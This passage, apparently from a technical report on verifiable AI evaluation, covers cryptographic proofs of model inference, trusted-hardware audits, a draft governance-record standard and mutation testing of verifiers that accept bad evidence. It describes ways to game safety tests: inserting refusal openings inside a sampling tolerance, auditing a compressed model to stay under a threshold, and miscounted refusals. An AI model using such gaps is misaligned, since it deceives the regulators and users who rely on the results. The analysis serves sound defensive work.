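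Published proving times can also differ widely for the same system. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter model. It also repeats an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a new proof for every token. Dividing one 803-second proof among about 2,048 tokens gives the 0.39 seconds per token in the table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once, so the lower figure is the better guide for a test in which the answers already exist.

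Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). One H100 graphics processor then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and a 24-thread processor checks it in 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary processing of the same text.

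That is far too much computation for every reply of a popular chatbot, but not for a test. If each exchange fits into 1,024 tokens, the developer with the 1,000 attacks could prove the whole test on a single H100 in about 2.6 hours, and an auditor could check the proofs in under five. *Beyond Training* (2026), a feasibility review from September, rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. FlashProve is still a research prototype, so the rating holds for commercial services, but the computation needed to prove a modest test is no longer the obstacle.

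The remaining obstacles concern what the proof covers. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). This limit rules out long tasks such as the 32-step simulated cyberattack. The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's top choices, and none matched at every position. Unless the developer also sold the whole-number version, the proof would therefore apply only to a model closely related to the product.

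*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the floating-point computation that providers actually run by checking a random sample of it. This adds another threshold, the tolerance for wrong computation. At the default of 50%, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, make nearly the whole computation wrong and so fail the check. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

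The default tolerance may suit customers who want the model they paid for, but it is dangerous in a safety test. The first few words of a reply often decide whether the model refuses, so a developer could insert the start of a refusal, let the model continue from there, and stay well within the tolerance. Song states that the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output. The prototype also takes 450 seconds to prove one reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far below frontier scale.

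Sampling also reduces the computation that proofs require in other systems. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along sampled paths, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model. In both cases, sampling can miss a small deviation.

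The developer also has to prove that the answers were graded correctly. This is easy for multiple-choice tests, because a circuit can compare each answer with the key. But if another AI model decides whether each reply was harmful, the developer has to prove that this model ran correctly too. If people decide, the proof covers only the replies, and the attack success rate still depends on the graders. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with programming tests, where the developer would have to prove that the generated code ran correctly.

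### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it ran. The processor signs a cryptographic hash of the loaded software with a key designed to stay inside the hardware. In RFC 9334, the processor's role is called the attester. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to let a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together.

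1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the protected area, the developer uploads it in encrypted form and the area produces a compressed version. It signs a record linking the fingerprints of the two.
2. **Audit.** The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions. The auditor uploads these and the developer uploads the model, both encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The protected area runs the test and signs a record that ties the model, the code and the questions to one overall result. The record goes into a transparency log.
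3. **Use.** A fresh protected area loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed record linking the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result.

Before uploading anything, each party checks that the signed fingerprint matches published software, so the developer can confirm that the auditor's program won't copy the weights.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the prototype with ordinary machines.

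| | Protected area | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protected area has an overhead of about 48 times relative to a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with the graphics processor. Most of the overhead comes from not using a graphics processor, and the paper predicts an overhead of about five times once the scheme runs on graphics processors with built-in protection.

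Compression matters more for compliance than the cost does. The signed record from the preparation step establishes that the compressed model came from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation of auditing the full one. In their results, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards for scores above 55%, the compressed model would stay under the limit while the full model exceeded it. A developer whose framework adds requirements as capability rises should therefore have to test the version it deploys.

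The hiring model is small enough to avoid this problem. An employer's software could refuse any reply without a valid record, and a rejected applicant could at least confirm that the audited model had processed the application. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) develops the same idea for AI systems that score grant proposals, where applicants and appeal boards rely on the record.

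Users have to trust the maker of the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware, so a record is only as secure as the particular chip and its latest security fixes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers and letting each user decide which makers to trust. This makes results harder to forge but leaks easier, because one compromised chip is enough to expose the model weights or the test questions. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't work on Google's or Amazon's own AI processors.

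### What the schemes bind and what they leave open

The first table lists what each scheme fixes so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

| Scheme | System | Data | Method | Measurement | Threshold | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | If the file names it | If the file names it | Yes | No | Yes | If an outsider dates the hash |
| Signed record in a log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the signer reports it | If included | A latest possible date |
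| Institutional attestation | If the request names it | No | No | Yes, as each service reports it | Yes | An expiry time for each fact |
| Zero-knowledge evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the proof states it | No |
| Attestable audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the test code contains it | The date in the log |

No scheme can show that the test measures the right property or that the threshold is appropriate. The second table lists whom a relying party still has to trust and indicates whether the tested model is the deployed one.

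| Scheme | Whom one still has to trust | Is the tested model the deployed one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | Whoever runs the test | Unproved |
| Signed record in a log | The signer | Proved only to someone who can hash the deployed model |
| Institutional attestation | Every service, and whoever chose the services and wrote the policy | Unproved unless a service checks it |
| Zero-knowledge evaluation | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software | Proved for each reply that comes with a proof |
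| Attestable audit | The hardware maker, and whoever reviewed the test code | Proved for replies from the protected area |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, makes the same point about treaties. Even if one state can verify that another's model scores below a limit, a separate analysis must show that the limit addresses the danger. The paper also distinguishes checking declared activity from checking that nothing is undeclared, which is the problem of the December test. Its methods for finding undeclared work look for thousands of chips running for months, so a test run is far too small for them to detect.

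The schemes work best when combined in the right order. For the hiring model, a regulator would first publish the threshold of 0.80 and the decision rule. The vendor would next commit to the weights, and a laboratory would then draw fresh applications and run the test in a protected area. The signed result would go into a public log, and each shortlisting decision would include a record showing that the audited model made it. The laboratory would never see the weights, but the vendor would still hold none of the three roles, so this would be grade 0.

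### A draft standard

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed records of how a company governs its AI systems. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it has no standards status. It expires in February 2027 unless renewed. Hillier works for Certisyn, the company named in the draft's file name.

The draft covers eight areas of control, from AI system inventory to incident response. An outside "issuing partner" compares the company's claims with evidence such as access logs and assigns each area one of three levels: Documented, Operational or Adversarial-ready. The lowest of the eight becomes the overall level unless the record states otherwise. The partner then registers the record publicly and anchors its hash on what the draft calls an immutable public settlement layer. Partners may also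 use a log built to RFC 9943, a design for transparent records that the task force published in June 2026.

Some of the rules address problems that have already come up in audits of AI companies. A partner must declare its conflicts of interest and may not have installed or operated the systems it is checking. At the highest level, a company that tests a model with reduced safeguards must monitor in real time whether the model stays inside the test environment. The draft's rationale for this rule describes events closely resembling the Hugging Face breach.

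The draft requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same result, and says outsiders can independently reconstruct its records. Yet it leaves the scoring method and its calibration out of scope. An outsider could confirm who issued a record and that nobody had altered it, but couldn't redo the scoring that rated a company Operational rather than Documented. The draft also states that it doesn't address whether the AI systems themselves are correct or safe.

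## Testing the software that checks assurance evidence

A signed test record is only useful if the program that reads it can reject it. For the hiring model, the employer's verifier has to reject any record with a ratio under 0.80. No verifier can detect whether the laboratory measured honestly, but a faulty one can also accept a record that fails the threshold.

Faults that make a verifier accept bad records are easy to miss because everything seems to work, whereas someone will soon complain if it rejects good ones.

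### Vacuous passes

Suppose the employer's programmers write that rule as "reject the record if it contains a ratio below 0.80". A record with a ratio of 0.75 fails, but a record with no ratio passes because nothing in it is below 0.80. The employer then sees the same "pass" as for a model that scored 0.90.

A verifier can report success along a path where it never made the comparison it was supposed to make. Hill (2026) calls this a vacuous pass in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*. Engineers who prove that a chip design has certain properties have long known that a property can hold for trivial reasons. Hill cites an IBM report that typically 20% of properties did so in the first runs, and that these cases always pointed to a real problem.

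Hill, an independent researcher, wrote a verifier for "evidence bundles" and then studied its faults. A bundle contains evidence files, a fingerprint of each file, headline numbers, and checks that recompute those numbers from the files. Hill's project copies accepted bundles into a public registry, so a false number the verifier misses ends up on a web page.

Giulio D'Erme, an outside engineer, audited the program and got it to accept a bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the real evidence contained three. The recomputation had run on an empty file and found no mismatch. D'Erme also found that the same bundle could pass on one computer and fail on another, depending on how each machine read text files.

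Hill merged the fix for the first fault and then found four more ways to get a false bundle accepted. In each, the program carried on instead of rejecting the bundle when something it needed was missing or in an unexpected form. In one case, it rejected wrong values but accepted a bundle that left the same values out. Hill's written specification had allowed the behaviour in two of the four cases.

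### Disabling one refusal at a time

Four hand-found faults don't show how much of a program is untested, so Hill measured it. The source code contained 112 statements that each record a reason for refusing a bundle. Hill's procedure, in its final form, is:

1. Check that the unaltered program passes all its tests.
2. Disable one refusal.
3. Run the ordinary tests, a check that a valid bundle still passes, and a set of deliberately altered bundles that the program should reject.
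4. Count the refusal as caught if any of these fails, then restore it and move on to the next.

The score is the number of disabled refusals that the tests catch, divided by the number of refusals that a bundle could trigger. In the hiring example, Hill's procedure would disable the line that refuses ratios under 0.80. If every test still passed, the tests would not have shown that the verifier can reject a ratio of 0.75.

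Programmers call this general approach mutation testing, and Hill credits earlier researchers with almost every part of it. Hill altered the checker, whereas most earlier studies of checking software altered the material the checker reads.

The tests initially caught 37 of the 112 disabled refusals and missed the other 75. Some of those 75 may have been redundant, since Hill didn't check each one at that stage, but Hill later found only five refusals that no bundle could trigger.

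Hill had already written 16 altered bundles to prove that the program could refuse. On their own they caught 10 of the 112. They could not have caught more than 16, because each bundle tests at most one refusal. If the program rejects a bundle for two separate reasons, disabling either one leaves the other in place, so the bundle tests neither.

| Stage | Refusals counted | Caught | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
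| Before the four fixes | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After the four fixes | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After a test for each uncaught refusal | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
| After covering the rest and later additions | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

Fixing the four known faults did not raise the score. The tests still caught 37 of the original 112 refusals, and they caught only two of the seven that the fixes added. Hill's project then gained 75 tests, one for each refusal originally missed. Each new test requires the exact list of reasons for rejection, so the software fails the test if it rejects a bundle for the wrong reason.

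The jump to 0.941 is less impressive than it looks, because the score measures whether tests detect the removal of a refusal, and the new tests were written to do that. Hill acknowledges this and adds that the comparison is also unequal in effort, with 75 new tests on one side and four fixes on the other.

Better evidence for the method came as the program grew. The score fell four times across eleven recorded values, including a drop from 1.000 to 0.972, each time because new refusals had no tests. Hill made a minimum score part of the project's automatic checks, which on their first run flagged a comparison that Hill had just added and not tested. The minimum is now 0.99. A full run on 143 refusals took under six minutes on an ordinary computer.

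### When the measuring tool has the same fault

The first run after the four fixes gave a false perfect score of 119 out of 119. The test suite was already failing for another reason, so the tests appeared to have caught every disabled refusal. This is why the procedure includes Step 1. On another occasion, Hill's script reported that the program had refused all 16 altered bundles, but the program had never started.

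Hill lists seven such failures, four of them in tools built to detect vacuous passes. A compliance team could easily make the same mistake. If a developer ran 1,000 attacks through a broken connection and counted every reply without harmful content as a refusal, it would report a failure rate of zero.

The programmer also controls the score's denominator. Hill showed that merging four refusals into one line would reduce the count by three without lowering the score below the 0.99 minimum, even though a single test could then cover all four. The tool now stops if the number of refusals changes unexpectedly.

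### What the perfect score missed

On 18 August 2026, D'Erme reported that the program never compares some declared accuracy figures with the evidence next to them. In Hill's example of a valid bundle, the declared accuracies for one set of results are 0.66 and 0.9, but the lists of failures imply materially lower figures. The program makes this comparison only for a set of control results.

The verifier scored 1.000 even though it accepted that bundle, because the method only disables refusals that exist, and nobody had written one for this case. For the same reason, the method pointed to three of the four faults that Hill had found by hand but not to the fourth, which was also a missing check. D'Erme found another gap, which allowed part of a bundle's evidence to be stored elsewhere on the computer doing the checking.

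This is probably the study's most important result for compliance documents. The hiring vendor's record could firmly tie the 0.75 ratio to the test data and still include an 86% accuracy figure that nothing checks. A buyer who saw "verified" at the top of the page would assume that both figures had been checked.

Hill tried to close part of this gap with a rule that at least one check must read each evidence file in a bundle. The registry contains five projects, all Hill's own, and the rule rejected bundles from three of them. Most of the unchecked files were reports written for people to read. Hill regards their claims as true but unverified. He suspects that authors generally bind the data a program reads more carefully than the report a person reads, but nobody has tested this on other people's work.

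A check can also read a file without using what is in it. Hill altered a value in each of 11 evidence files that the checks refer to, and the bundle still passed in four cases. The altered values were minor, such as a format version, but the rule about reading files does not distinguish minor values from important ones.

Disabling refusals also doesn't show whether the tests would detect a wrong threshold. If a programmer typed 0.70 instead of 0.80, a test with a ratio of 0.10 would still pass. With that error in place, the test would fail only if the refusal were also disabled. The hiring verifier needs one test just under 0.80 and another at exactly 0.80. Hill plans to preregister a later study that alters comparisons and boundaries.

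All of these numbers come from one program, measured by the person who wrote it on bundles from their own projects. D'Erme supplied the only outside check. The 0.330 is therefore very weak evidence of how well anyone else tests a verifier. But the code is public, so others can repeat the measurement on it or on their own software.

### The same fault in widely used tools

Cosign is the Sigstore project's tool for signing software and checking signatures. A user can ask it whether a file has a particular type of signed statement. According to *CVE-2022-35929* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 1.10.1 could report success when the file had no statement of that type but had a valid one of another type. In the hiring example, an employer checking for a signed fairness test would get a pass because the vendor had signed a list of software components.

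GitHub's command-line tool had a similar fault until February 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) reports that the tool returned a success code when no signed statements were present. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) specifies that this happened only when the file had a statement of a different type, and that the tool did print a failure message. A person reading the screen would have seen the failure, but an automated release system that read only that code would have gone ahead.

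Cosign's maintainers have since had to fix related faults. In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026) reported that one of its commands could print "Verified OK" for a signed statement that it couldn't parse, or for one of the wrong type, unless the user had switched on a further check. NVD's *CVE-2026-22703*, from January, reports that Cosign could accept an entry from the public signature log that was unrelated to the file being checked. This matters to anyone who uses such a log to date a threshold, because an unrelated entry doesn't establish the date. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign package* shows that the maintainers had already fixed two faults involving log entries in 2022.

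These cases show that vacuous passes aren't limited to small projects with one author, but not how common such passes are. Cosign may appear so often because many people examine it.

NovaFabric, an open-source program that stores an AI agent's run as a sealed record and exports it for auditors, has also had a faulty check. Its developer, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), disclosed in an October technical report, *NovaFabric*, that the server's check had once returned "valid: true" for bundles that someone had altered. The server now runs the same verifier as the command-line tool. The report also distinguishes "intact" from "trusted". Each bundle contains the key for checking its own signature, so unless the user specifies whose key to expect, a pass shows only that the contents agree with each other.

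An evaluation of the same tool in September had already found several misleading signs of success. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew a perfect score for removing secrets from records because the test cases contained no secrets. In rebuilt tests with 14 kinds of secrets, the tool removed them all, but it also destroyed three of nine harmless items until it was fixed. An earlier version had recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals in any real run, and gave no error. A server set up without its database tables accepted 41,774 uploads, reported success each time and wrote nothing to its index.

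The missing approvals are the worrying part for compliance, because an auditor who searched those records for unapproved actions might have found no approvals at all or, if the rule was carelessly written, no violations.

### Four rules for verifiers

Every published number or statement, whether in the front-page summary or the data file, should name the evidence behind it, and the verifier should recompute it or mark it as unchecked. A vendor that can't link its claim of 86% accuracy to evidence can still publish it, but shouldn't label it "verified".

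A verifier should treat missing evidence as a failure and refuse any record in which a required field is absent, unreadable or of an unknown type. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, adds a useful third verdict, "unproven". A verifier that handles only the basic checks must give this verdict to every claim with evidence, because it hasn't examined that evidence. The employer's software must then not count "unproven" as a pass.

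The objection to strict checking is that it will reject honest records for trivial reasons, as happened to Hill. Copying the project to a Windows computer with default settings changed the line endings in its text files, and the program then rejected a valid bundle. That was a nuisance, but the failure was visible and somebody fixed it. Hill also points out that the specification of in-toto, the format for signed build records, warns that files can slip in if a list of rules doesn't end by refusing everything else, yet it leaves that last rule optional. Users will often forget to add it.

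Outsiders need published test results for the verifier, along with its exact version, the policy it applied, and the cases it should accept and refuse. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026), a study of the European digital identity wallet, treats as its central question whether someone else can rerun the same verifier with the same policy. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) shows a good format for the cases a verifier should refuse. Each case makes a single change to a valid example and names the rule that must refuse it, because a bundle that fails for two reasons doesn't properly test either rule.

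Test results have to include the reason for each rejection, because a correct count of rejections can still be misleading. On the Windows copy of Hill's project, the program still rejected all 20 altered bundles, but 14 of them no longer failed for the reason they were meant to test.

A second party should write its own verifier. If the only program that can check a hiring vendor's records comes from the vendor, the vendor regains much of the power to judge its own compliance, even where a regulator set the threshold. Comparing two verifiers is also a good way to find faults. *MutMem-V2* (2026), a system for controlling changes to an AI agent's memory, has two verifiers that share no verification code. They agree on the verdict and the exact reason in all 72 public test cases, but both come from the same project.

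A verifier for the AIREP protocol is closer to what is needed. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, who proposed the draft standard for governance records, wrote it independently. Abak reports that it agreed with the expected results in 17 cases and disagreed in one. In that case, the expected result was that the cryptographic check had passed, but Hillier's program reported that it had not evaluated the signature because an earlier check had failed. The expected result was wrong because it recorded a vacuous pass. The test wasn't blind, since Hillier had the expected results in advance, but his program still exposed the error.

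*Who Assures the Verifier?* proposes an event, run by an outside body, at which at least three independent products check the same signed records. The organisers would also plant faults to see whether the test cases detect them.

Verifiers built from the same specification share its mistakes. In an audit, D'Erme questioned a rule in Hill's specification that gave unrecognised severity labels zero weight in a security score. The specification described this as intended, so the objection lapsed. Hill later found that the same rule let a bundle with failed security tests claim a perfect score. Every verifier that followed the specification would have passed the bundle, and the only fix was to change the rule.
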